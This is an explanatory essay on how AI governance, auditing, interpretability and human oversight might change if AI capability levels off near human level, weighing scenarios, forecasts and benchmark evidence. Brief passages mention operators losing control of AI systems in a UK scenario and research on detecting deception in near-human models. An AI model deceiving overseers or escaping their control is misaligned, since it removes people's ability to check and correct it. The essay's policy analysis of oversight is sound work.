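# AI governance if capability levels off near human level

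## What a plateau near human level means

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, standards and company practices meant to keep AI systems safe and under control. Much of it depends on a guess about how capable future systems will be. The best systems may reach roughly the ability of skilled people and then hardly improve for some years. If regulators and developers came to expect such a plateau, what should they do differently?

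The question is especially relevant to auditing, interpretability and human oversight. Auditing is the independent examination of an AI system and its developer against stated criteria. An auditor might check whether a model will help a user write malicious software, and whether the company followed its own safety procedures. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from the numbers inside the trained network and how they interact. Human oversight covers the arrangements by which people can understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system does, from a clerk who approves each payment to an engineer who can shut the system down.

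Nobody has yet observed such a plateau. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, still finds exponential gains on tasks whose results a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Some researchers nonetheless expect the gains to run out. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, relays a Stanford study's view that scaling, or training ever larger models on ever more data, is hitting limits. The plateau is therefore a supposition about the future, and a fairly vague one until someone defines the terms.

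### Plateau, slowdown and ceiling

A plateau is a period of years in which the best AI systems stop improving or improve very slowly. In a slowdown, they still improve noticeably, but more slowly than before. A ceiling is a level of ability that a method cannot pass however much anyone spends on it.

No agreed number separates a plateau from a slowdown. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) measure ability partly by the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. In their slowdown scenario, that length keeps doubling, but each doubling takes 30 per cent longer. In their plateau scenario, it doubles once more after 2025 and then stays constant until 2030. As historical parallels, they cite antibiotic discovery, which slowed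 after the 1960s as researchers used up the easy finds, and the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

Passenger aircraft also show why a plateau need not be a ceiling. Drag climbs so steeply near the speed of sound that faster passenger flight became impractical, though not impossible. AI abilities could likewise level off because investors lose patience, even if the method could still be improved. A method can also have a ceiling without causing a plateau, if developers switch to another method in time.

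Developers could also choose a plateau. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed slowing the development of the most advanced models on safety grounds, and that Anthropic has delayed training its next generation by at least six weeks, to January. A six-week delay is too short to count as a plateau. A halt of several years would look like one on a chart, but the developers could end it by changing their minds, so it is a less reliable basis for long-term policy than a plateau with technical causes.

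### What exactly levels off

People who argue about whether AI has plateaued are often talking about different things. Some mean the base model, which is the trained network before anyone adds tools, instructions or extra computing time. Developers can track it with a measure called perplexity. A language model assigns a probability *p* to each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log *p* over the tokens that actually came next, so a better predictor has a lower score. In November, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed perplexity as a yardstick for coordinating a slowdown.

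*AI Development Speed Limits* (Under30CEO, 2026) reports that OpenAI's perplexity scores fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. These figures are second-hand and presumably on a logarithmic scale, since standard perplexity is never below 1. Pachocki concedes that reasoning techniques can make a system more capable without changing its score.

That concession is why the whole system needs separate treatment. The system is the base model plus its tools, its instructions and the computing time it gets to work through a problem. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) finds that abilities could still grow during a marked slowdown, as developers find new ways to integrate AI and turn it into products. Such improvements, which do not come from a better base model, are called non-model gains.

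AI's effects in the world, such as work done, jobs lost, drugs discovered and frauds committed, change more slowly than its abilities. The National's opinion piece *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of organisations in one survey used AI in at least one business function in 2025, but the use of agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) stayed in single digits in almost every function. It also reports that generative AI accounted for 5.7 per cent of working hours that year. Factories took years to reorganise around electric motors, and if AI follows that pattern, its effects could keep growing long after its abilities stop improving.

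A plateau means that the capability of the whole system levels off. If only the base model stops improving, that may cause a plateau, but it isn't one by itself. Disappointing effects from AI might also help cause one, since weak returns discourage investment.

### How near is "near human level"?

A system is near human level if one running copy performs at a level between a trained worker and the best experts on most cognitive tasks. Every part of this definition involves a choice, and other writers have chosen differently.

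The meaning of "near human level" depends on which humans an AI system is compared with. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a scale by Morris and colleagues in which a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. "Near human level" spans all of these grades, so the capability gap, meaning the difference in ability between an AI system and whoever oversees it, could be nil at the bottom of the range for a trained overseer and large at the top.

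Teams of experts lie outside the band. An airliner is the work of thousands of engineers, none of whom could design it alone. *From AGI to ASI* reserves the term artificial superintelligence (ASI) for systems that outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. A system that outperformed every individual expert, but not such groups, would therefore be above human level without being superintelligent.

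Judging a single copy of a model is probably the most consequential choice in defining the plateau. A trained model is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as chips and money allow, so a plateau in what each copy can do doesn't limit the number of copies. A million copies of a model that works as well as a competent accountant could do as much good or harm as a million accountants. How much more capable the copies are as a group depends on how well they divide the work and catch each other's mistakes, which can improve while the individual copy stays the same. The line between one copy and a group is blurry because developers already sell products in which several copies work together. It seems best to treat better teamwork among copies as a non-model gain and to report the number of copies separately.

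"Near human level" describes the quality of a system's results, so its speed also needs to be measured separately. The baseline picture of superintelligence in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) combines quality, speed and number. It consists of many systems, each more capable than the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed. Hobbs and colleagues separate these elements. A system might exceed people quantitatively, by doing familiar intellectual work faster, on a larger scale or more accurately, or qualitatively, by doing work that people cannot do at all.

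The last choice is whether a system must reach human level on every task or only on most. Current systems are far better at some tasks than at others, and *From AGI to ASI* assumes that the first AGI will already be superhuman on many of them. Requiring human level on every task would therefore delay the label until the system's weakest skills caught up, when it would already be well past people at nearly everything else. "Most cognitive tasks" avoids this delay but invites disagreement about which tasks to count.

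### Three test cases

Suppose a system reasons like a competent professional at fifty times the speed. It is near human level by the definition, since a competent professional could produce anything it produces, given enough time, but anyone who relied on that label alone would badly misjudge the system. In an eight-hour day, one copy does 400 hours of work, or fifty working days. If checking the work takes a tenth as long as doing it, one copy keeps five reviewers busy full time. In a race, speed can also let the system do things that a human of the same skill could not. For example, an intruder that works fifty times faster than a network's defenders may get in before the defenders close a security gap, where a human intruder of the same skill would be too slow.

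A system that exceeds experts in mathematics but fails at long projects is harder to classify, and the AI systems of late 2026 resembled this. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In the same month, METR published results on tasks that need judgement. Its researchers considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed to be useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

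Models show a similar weakness on long projects. The International AI Safety Report found them less reliable on projects with many steps, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam goes further, using OpenAI's and Google's internal data to argue that systems manage much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He is sceptical of forecasts of rapid progress and has little or no data from Anthropic, but his conclusion is broadly in line with METR's findings on open-ended work.

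Suppose a system is superhuman at mathematics but fails at projects that run for weeks. It might easily pass a set of exam questions, but it would fail at most professional jobs, which are made of such projects. Whether it is near human level therefore depends on whether one counts questions or jobs. Counting jobs seems better for governance, because auditors and overseers care about what happens when somebody gives the system a job. By that measure the system is below human level overall but superhuman at mathematics, so a rule that assumes it is roughly equal to its overseer would be unsafe for mathematical work.

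In the remaining case, the base model has not changed for two years while its tools keep improving. If better tools take the system from finishing day-long tasks to finishing week-long ones, its abilities have risen a lot and there is no plateau. Capability has leveled off only if the tools add small conveniences and no new abilities. Hobbs and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which general progress largely stalls but developers train agents to monitor their own work better, making them reliable at simple computer tasks. Someone who tracked only perplexity might report little change over the two years in any of these cases.

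### Levelling off in published scenarios

Governments and think tanks have described futures in which AI progress slows. The paper by Hobbs and colleagues is the most detailed. It was published in February 2026, uses evidence up to October 2025, assigns no probabilities and does not represent the OECD's official view. It scores systems from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each. The UK scenarios, from June 2026, group five stories into three trajectories and also assign no probabilities. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), includes a story called "Plateau" that begins in mid-2025, when developers start to run short of good training data.

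| Scenario | Ability reached | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues, "Progress Stalls" | Scores of 2–3; software tasks of 4 hours | Below |
| Hobbs and colleagues, "Progress Slows" | Scores of 2–4; software tasks of 2 days | Below |
| Government Office for Science, Trajectory 1 (slowed) | Beats experts at software and cybersecurity; weaker at open-ended work | Ahead on a minority of tasks |
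| Government Office for Science, Trajectory 2 (continued) | Projects of a month or longer | Matches the average person on most tasks, still improving |
| CFG, "Plateau" | Useful narrow applications; agents lose track of long tasks | Below |

In almost all the scenarios here in which AI levels off, it does so below human level. In Hobbs and colleagues' scenarios, AI reaches a score of 5 only in "Progress Accelerates", and only for the seven abilities that are not mainly physical. In the UK scenarios, AI matches the average person only where rapid progress continues.

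Some of the details are also out of date. In "Progress Stalls", AI systems can complete 4-hour software tasks in 2030, but the Government Office for Science cites a METR figure of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. Both figures refer to tasks that systems complete about half the time, so they are reasonably comparable. If progress stalled now, capability would level off at a higher level than Hobbs and colleagues describe.

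If AI capability stalls below human level, a skilled reviewer can usually do the work better than the system can, and so has a good chance of spotting its mistakes. That advantage shrinks or disappears if capability levels off near human level, so conclusions about safety in the below-human scenarios don't automatically apply.

The two UK scenarios with slowed progress, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", both score 1 out of 5 for capability, but their effects differ. In "Slow Burn", defences mostly hold and organisations give AI little autonomy. In "Open Frontier", powerful models are free to download, attackers generally outpace defenders, and operators occasionally lose control of systems altogether. Knowing that capability has levelled off therefore does little to predict AI's effects. CFG also gives its plateau two endings. In one, the plateau ends with a single training run that uses five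 times the computing power of any earlier public model.

None of the three groups has put together a scenario for a plateau near human level, so it has to be built from these parts. Hobbs and colleagues allow for one, noting that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off. The simplest scenario holds AI's abilities at the level of the UK's Trajectory 2 for several years, while the number of copies, their speed and their use in the economy keep growing.

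## Reasons to expect a plateau and evidence against it

Anyone predicting a plateau near human level has to explain both why AI progress would stop and why it would stop there instead of well below or well above human ability. Most arguments for a plateau cover only one of these. For example, a shortage of data or money could halt progress, but it could do so at any level. A method that learns by copying people has a natural stopping point near human ability, but developers may not keep using it.

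### Learning from human text

In *On the future of language models*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2023) expects the progress of foundation models to slow near peak human performance. Developers train these models only to predict the next word in a huge body of text. People wrote nearly all of that text, so the models get their abilities by emulating what people write. Once their answers are about as good as the best human answers, he argues, better emulation brings little further gain. He therefore thinks it a mistake in principle to extend the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far into the superhuman range.

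He restricts the argument to abilities that a model picks up from the text, such as knowing the law or giving strategic advice. It doesn't cover abilities that belong to the training process itself, such as how well the process learns a language.

Cotton-Barratt also describes two ways models could exceed human level. Developers can train a model on success at a task instead of on resemblance to human text. This should work well where success is easy to measure and data are plentiful, as in chess, and badly for a task like building a profitable company. Developers can also give the model more time to think. People often answer better after reflection, and running a model for longer is cheap, so a model whose immediate answers are as good as a person's could do better than people once it reflects. If extra thinking were the only route, he suggests, the limit might be what groups of people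 could achieve by working slowly and carefully, which is already above the near-human band.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting human text can require more than human ability. He imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The person who wrote the page only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes, which is far harder. Similarly, scientists get the results in their papers from experiments, while the model has to guess them. Training therefore keeps rewarding a model for improving after it has matched the people who wrote the text.

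Cotton-Barratt accepts much of this. He writes that a perfect predictor of human text would need to do harder things than people can. But he has doubts about real networks, which are limited in size and in how much calculation they can do for each word. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly argues that the lowest possible error on a task is a poor guide to the error a particular system will reach. Training therefore rewards superhuman prediction, but it is unclear how much of that reward any affordable network could gain.

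This dispute matters less than it did in 2023, because developers now rely heavily on both of Cotton-Barratt's exceptions. By 2024, another commenter had already called the question of a model trained only on human text one of only academic interest. The imitation argument still has some force for work that is hard to check automatically, because developers have less to train on there besides human examples. If it is right, judgement and strategy would level off near human ability while mathematics and programming keep improving. METR's finding that models score philosophical arguments worse than people do fits this pattern, though it would also fit if judgement were improving later than other skills.

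### Running short of data, chips and money

AI has improved largely because developers have kept multiplying the data, computing power and money they put into it. They can't do so indefinitely. Unless better methods make up the difference, progress should slow when growth in these inputs slows.

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* expects developers to run out of natural text around 2029. It also estimates that the computing power used for training will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that repeating the progress made in about six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives economic reasons for a similar slowdown. It argues that investors facing costs of hundreds of billions of dollars and uncertain returns will expand in steps, waiting to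 see what each generation of products earns. Larger projects also take longer to build, which delays each step further.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has done some of the most detailed work on how much these inputs improve AI models. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much computing power. If error *E* is proportional to *C*^(−α), where *C* is computing power, then α = log 2 / log 1,000,000, or about 0.05. If computing power grows fourfold each year, halving the error takes about ten years. If growth becomes three times slower, roughly as *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts, it takes about thirty. However, a small fall in prediction error can go with a large gain in what a system can usefully do.

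Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Scaling it up added little to the total computing power at first because developers began with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much computing power as the initial training on text, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9 per cent. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

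Reinforcement learning also needs a larger increase in compute than thinking time does to produce the same gain. Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that an improvement which takes 100 times more thinking takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Longer thinking, however, adds to the cost of every use of the model.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026), Ord expected a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought developers could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched the initial training, and could probably afford another tenfold increase after that. He also warned that benchmarks might hide the slowdown. METR's measure of task length could keep rising because developers spend more on each task. Reinforcement learning also mostly improves abilities whose results a computer can check, and benchmarks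 tend to measure those same abilities.

The main uncertainty is whether researchers will find another input worth scaling, or a way to get more from the existing ones, and Ord says nobody knows. Funding could also last longer than he expects. A participant in the same thread cites OpenAI's argument that better models lead to better products, and that revenue from those products pays for the next round of computing power. The forecast in *Slowdown After 2028* applies only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029.

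Still, the case for some slowing is fairly strong. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* says that a common mistake in forecasting AI is to assume inputs will keep growing at the same rate, and it is hard to see how they could. But slower growth in inputs would more naturally cause a slowdown than a plateau, and limits on chips or budgets give no particular reason for progress to stop at human level. The level the systems reached would depend on how capable they already were when inputs ran short.

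### Tasks with little room above people

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that this will make little difference on some important tasks, because trained people already perform close to the best possible level. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss with better than 50 per cent accuracy. If elections and wars depend enough on chance, a much more capable forecaster would predict them only slightly better than trained people do.

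*AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts both predictions as already falsified or soon to be. By late 2026 there was good evidence on both subjects, and it pointed in different directions.

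AI had roughly caught up with people at forecasting. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes a contest on 99 questions between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, or bots, from a separate qualifying set. Metaculus, which runs a forecasting platform, combined each team's predictions. When the answer to a question turned out to be yes, the bots' score was 100 × ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* was their probability and *q* the professionals'. The bots averaged −1.25, meaning the professionals gave roughly 1.3 per cent more probability to what happened. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference could easily be luck. A year earlier the bots had averaged −20, a gap of about 22 per cent.

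The professionals had more time than the bots (three days for each question, compared with an hour and a half) and could discuss questions with each other. Taken individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants forecast events over four months, such as the price of oil and the spread of a virus outbreak. One man built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. But the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the cup did not test forecasts over several years.

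*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes tournament wins like these as closer to "exhibition results" than strict comparisons. It gives more weight to a July finding by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people and machines predict events. FRI could no longer statistically distinguish AI from skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, adds that the professional team had won every direct comparison with the bots up to that point.

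AI may also do worse on less familiar kinds of question, such as conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another (for example, how a new law would affect the chance that crime rises). *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions when FRI tested it about a year earlier. Experts the author spoke to thought AI still trailed the best human forecasters on these questions.

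So far, the forecasting results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. AI should level off near parity with people if they are already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, and keep improving if they aren't, so reaching parity doesn't show which is true. Ordinary forecasters were clearly not close to the limit, since the best forecasters in a 2015 study cited by the Hindustan Times judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular ones judged events 60 days away. It is not known whether forecasts can be much better than those of the best people, but the professional contests of 2027 should help to settle this.

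The evidence on persuasion seems less consistent with a ceiling. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, then rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, as well as random online workers. All except the online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

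| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of online workers | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics 7 days in advance | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 4.1 |

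The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. It helped only slightly, if at all. The figure for coached debaters compares them with AI in the same experiment, where AI led by 6.0 points before the coaching.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

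Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that none of this tests their prediction. They had discounted an earlier study in which people donated a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity voluntarily. Nobody in the new experiments did anything dangerous or seriously against their own interest. The participants were also survey volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. But the broader claim that trained people are close to the limit of persuasion now looks doubtful for text conversations.

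AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95 per cent interval −1.7 to +1.6). Under those limits, the AI performed about as well as the best people tested. It won without them because it could say much more in the same conversation, and a plateau in the quality of its arguments would not prevent that.

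The effects also faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

### A plateau by choice

Governments or developers might also stop AI progress deliberately. If they judge the next systems too dangerous and can restrict something that every developer needs, they can keep capability roughly where it is. A plateau near human level is easier to explain if somebody chose that level than if technical limits happened to fall there.

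In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues for legally capping the computing power used to train a model at 10²⁷ operations and the computing power used to run it at 10²⁰ operations per second. The second cap matters because faster hardware could let a system think at many times human speed even if nobody trained a better one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something looser in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for developers to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed on its own to accepting the evaluators and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to do the same. It is harder for one company to coordinate the pace alone, and even a successful agreement might slow progress without causing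 a plateau.

An imposed plateau needs enforcement because the next improvement is still available. If a method has reached its technical limit, a company that spends ten times as much gets almost nothing for it, so nobody has to stop it. If the limit is only legal, the same spending might give the company a large lead over rivals who obey. Developers and countries therefore have a reason to cheat, and a further reason if they suspect that others are cheating. Enforcement requires somebody to know where the large data centres are, check what they are doing and punish violations, including those in other countries.

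The limit also has to keep up with better methods. If researchers halve the computing power needed for a given result each year, then after five years a developer at a fixed cap can get results that would have required 32 times the cap at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or accept that ability will continue to rise. Pachocki's perplexity yardstick would leave a similar gap, since it misses gains made outside the model. An imposed plateau is quite possible, but it would probably be less flat than a technical one and would depend on years of political support.

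### Whether human level is a special point

Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in earlier essays, argue that there is no reason for machines to stop near human ability. The difference between an average person and a genius seems enormous to people, but both have nearly the same kind of brain. The human range is narrow compared with the range from a mouse to the most capable machine that physics allows. Human brains also had to fit through a birth canal and run on food, and computers don't have those limits. A process that improves machines quickly enough to bring them up to the human range should soon take them past it.

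Cotton-Barratt thinks this is right for many technologies but doesn't apply straightforwardly to a system that learns by emulation. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture more completely because they don't think minds can be ranked on a single scale. They add that people working with tools, including AI, should count as more capable. But the argument doesn't require a precise scale, since it can be made separately for each task by asking whether machines improved more slowly once they reached human performance.

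The research group AI Impacts collected histories of how long AI took to move through the range of human skill at particular tasks. Chess programs took about half a century to get from beginner level to beyond the best human players, and Go programs took about three decades. In one well-known test of image recognition, programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years.

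These histories don't fully support either side. In chess and Go, programs took decades to cross the range of human ability, so machines do not always cross it quickly. But the programs kept improving after they beat the best players, so they did not plateau at human level. A change of method could also speed up progress drastically. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, took only hours to become better at chess than any human. Because these tasks have clear scores, their histories are much weaker evidence about tasks like managing a company or judging a philosophical argument, where a plateau is more plausible.

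Benchmark results up to autumn 2026 show no levelling off:

- Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. Epoch's published figures put the best model at 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. It estimates the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.
- ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5 per cent in March 2026, 30 per cent in July and 62.7 per cent in September, the last for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.
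- FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of extremely difficult mathematics problems. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score had gone from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent, though Epoch had corrected the problems and reduced their number in between.

The foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with supporting software that used features designed by OpenAI, and the same model scored 99.9 per cent. Gains from outside the model itself can evidently be very large, so a lot of progress might remain even if base models stall.

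These results count strongly against the view that AI has already reached a plateau. They count less against Ord's view, because he expected the main slowdown to begin in 2027 and thought benchmarks would understate it. All three measures rely mostly on answers that a computer can check. FrontierMath Tier 4 also can no longer show whether models are improving, because a model that has solved nearly all of its problems can't raise its score much.

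### How likely a plateau is

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will match people. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), FRI asked about systems that outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such systems exist before 2100. Assuming they arrive by then, the median expert expected them in 2050, and the median forecaster with an outstanding record expected them in 2047.

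The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, the 12 hours that METR measured in February 2026 would grow to about 2,000 hours, a full working year, in roughly the second half of 2028.

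Neither group is forecasting a plateau. A date of 2050 could reflect a decade without progress, but it could equally reflect slow, steady improvement, or a few hard-to-automate occupations that keep AI from meeting a very demanding definition. FRI has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The faster forecast depends on a trend continuing, and the arguments about inputs are reasons to doubt that it will. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord concludes that there isn't enough evidence to determine when AI will begin to transform the world, and that people should be uncertain about the timing.

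The same uncertainty applies to a plateau, and none of these sources gives a probability for one that lasts several years near human level. As a very rough estimate, if there is a 40 per cent chance that AI levels off for several years at some point before the late 2030s, and a one in three chance that such a plateau would be near human level on most cognitive tasks, the chance of both is about 13 per cent. Someone more convinced by the limits on inputs might put these chances at 60 per cent and one in two, which gives 30 per cent. These numbers are guesses, but a figure between about one in ten and one in three seems defensible, while confidence that such a plateau will or won't happen does not.

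A partial plateau is considerably more likely, in which AI stays near human level at tasks that depend on judgement but moves far ahead in mathematics and programming. That wouldn't be a plateau of the whole system, and a single score like Epoch's could easily fail to show it. Ord's prediction provides an early test of the case for a plateau caused by limited inputs. That case will be much weaker if systems improve as quickly through 2027 as they did in 2026, including on long and open-ended work.

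## How policy is argued to change if a plateau is expected

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument from an expected plateau to a change in AI policy. Several writers defend parts of it, usually for other purposes. Joined together, the parts run as follows:

1. People can check the work of systems that are not much more capable than they are.
2. Once systems stop changing, the methods and standards for examining them can catch up.
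3. Most of the remaining harm then comes from how people use AI, how much of it they use and how badly they deploy it.
4. Governments and developers should therefore move effort from preparing for superhuman systems to lasting arrangements for auditing, interpretability and oversight.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the first and third steps. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that people can control AI without solving alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave as people intend. They also argue that harm from AI occurs when someone deploys it, so policy has the most leverage at deployment. But their case doesn't depend on a plateau, because they think AI will change society slowly even if its abilities keep rising quickly.

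The second step reverses the familiar complaint that AI changes too fast for regulators to keep up. The fourth step follows from the other three only with extra assumptions.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The premises describe conditions during a plateau, but governments have to set budgets before they know whether one is coming. Suppose £1 million spent on lasting safeguards prevents 10 units of harm if there is a plateau and 4 if there isn't, while the same amount spent on preparing for superhuman systems prevents 1 unit if there is a plateau and 12 if there isn't. If the chance of a plateau is 25 per cent, the safeguards prevent 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5 units on average, and the preparation prevents 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 12 = 9.25. The safeguards prevent more harm on average only if the chance of a plateau is above about 47 per cent.

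These figures are invented. In practice, the first million spent on preparing for either outcome would probably do more good than the tenth, so it makes sense to fund both. But if the chance of a plateau near human level is between one in ten and one in three, that possibility is a fairly weak reason to take money away from preparing for superhuman systems. The reason is stronger if that preparation achieves little anyway, perhaps because nobody knows what such systems will be like.

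The choice is also less stark than the fourth step suggests, because some work serves both purposes. A method that reliably detects deception in a near-human model might still work on a more capable one, or at least give researchers a starting point.

The claim that most harm comes from how people use AI counts partly against the conclusion. If criminals use AI to write convincing requests for money, a bank can stop many of these frauds by phoning customers before it makes large transfers. That works whichever model wrote the message, and interpretability research contributes nothing to it. So this third premise favours protecting the people and institutions that AI might harm, whereas the first two favour examining AI systems. Someone who accepts all three could reasonably spend most of the money outside the AI industry.

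People who can check a system's work may not do so. Checking takes time and money, and a fast system with many copies produces a lot to check.

### Which safeguards would gain most from a halt

Governance mechanisms probably weaken at different rates as AI becomes more capable, so a plateau would help some much more than others. The ranking below is based on reasoning about how each mechanism works, not on measurements.

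| Mechanism | Why it weakens as AI improves | Likely effect of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing and adversarial testing | Possible behaviours multiply faster than tests | Large gain |
| International monitoring | The prospect of a breakthrough makes cheating worthwhile | Gain, while nobody expects a breakthrough |
| Legal liability | It gets harder to tell who or what caused the harm | Some gain, as courts build up precedents |
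| Company self-regulation | Competition makes caution expensive | Unclear: less of a race to be first, more competition on price |
| Limits on computing power | Better methods achieve more with the same chips | Little gain, possibly a loss |

Auditing would gain the most from a plateau because rising capability is the main obstacle to it. An agent that can use 10 tools and usually takes 3 steps has 1,000 possible sequences of tools. With 20 tools and 6 steps, it has 64 million. Auditors can't add tests nearly that fast, and they mostly test for problems that resemble past ones. If systems stopped changing, every problem that auditors found would remain worth testing for, and their knowledge would accumulate.

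Limits on computing power could become less effective if AI capability levels off. They work relatively well while AI improves, because chips are physical objects that governments can count. But researchers could still reduce the computing power that the best systems need after their capabilities stop improving. A fixed limit would then miss smaller users whose chips were now enough for a near-human system, and a legal cap on training would have the same problem.

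This gives some support to the first of three conclusions that people might draw from a plateau, which is to invest more in auditing, interpretability and oversight because they can now work. That conclusion assumes that extra spending achieves more when systems are stable, which is plausible for the initial work of developing tests and training auditors. But a stable system may also need less spending afterwards, since one thorough audit of an unchanged model can serve for years. The conclusion also depends on a judgement that the remaining harms are serious enough to justify the cost.

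### Resilience instead of restriction

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal in its own right. Against catastrophic risks, they want governments to rely mainly on resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Defending against superintelligence might call for central control of AI, but that would concentrate power and worsen the problem they worry about more, which is people using AI for their own ends.

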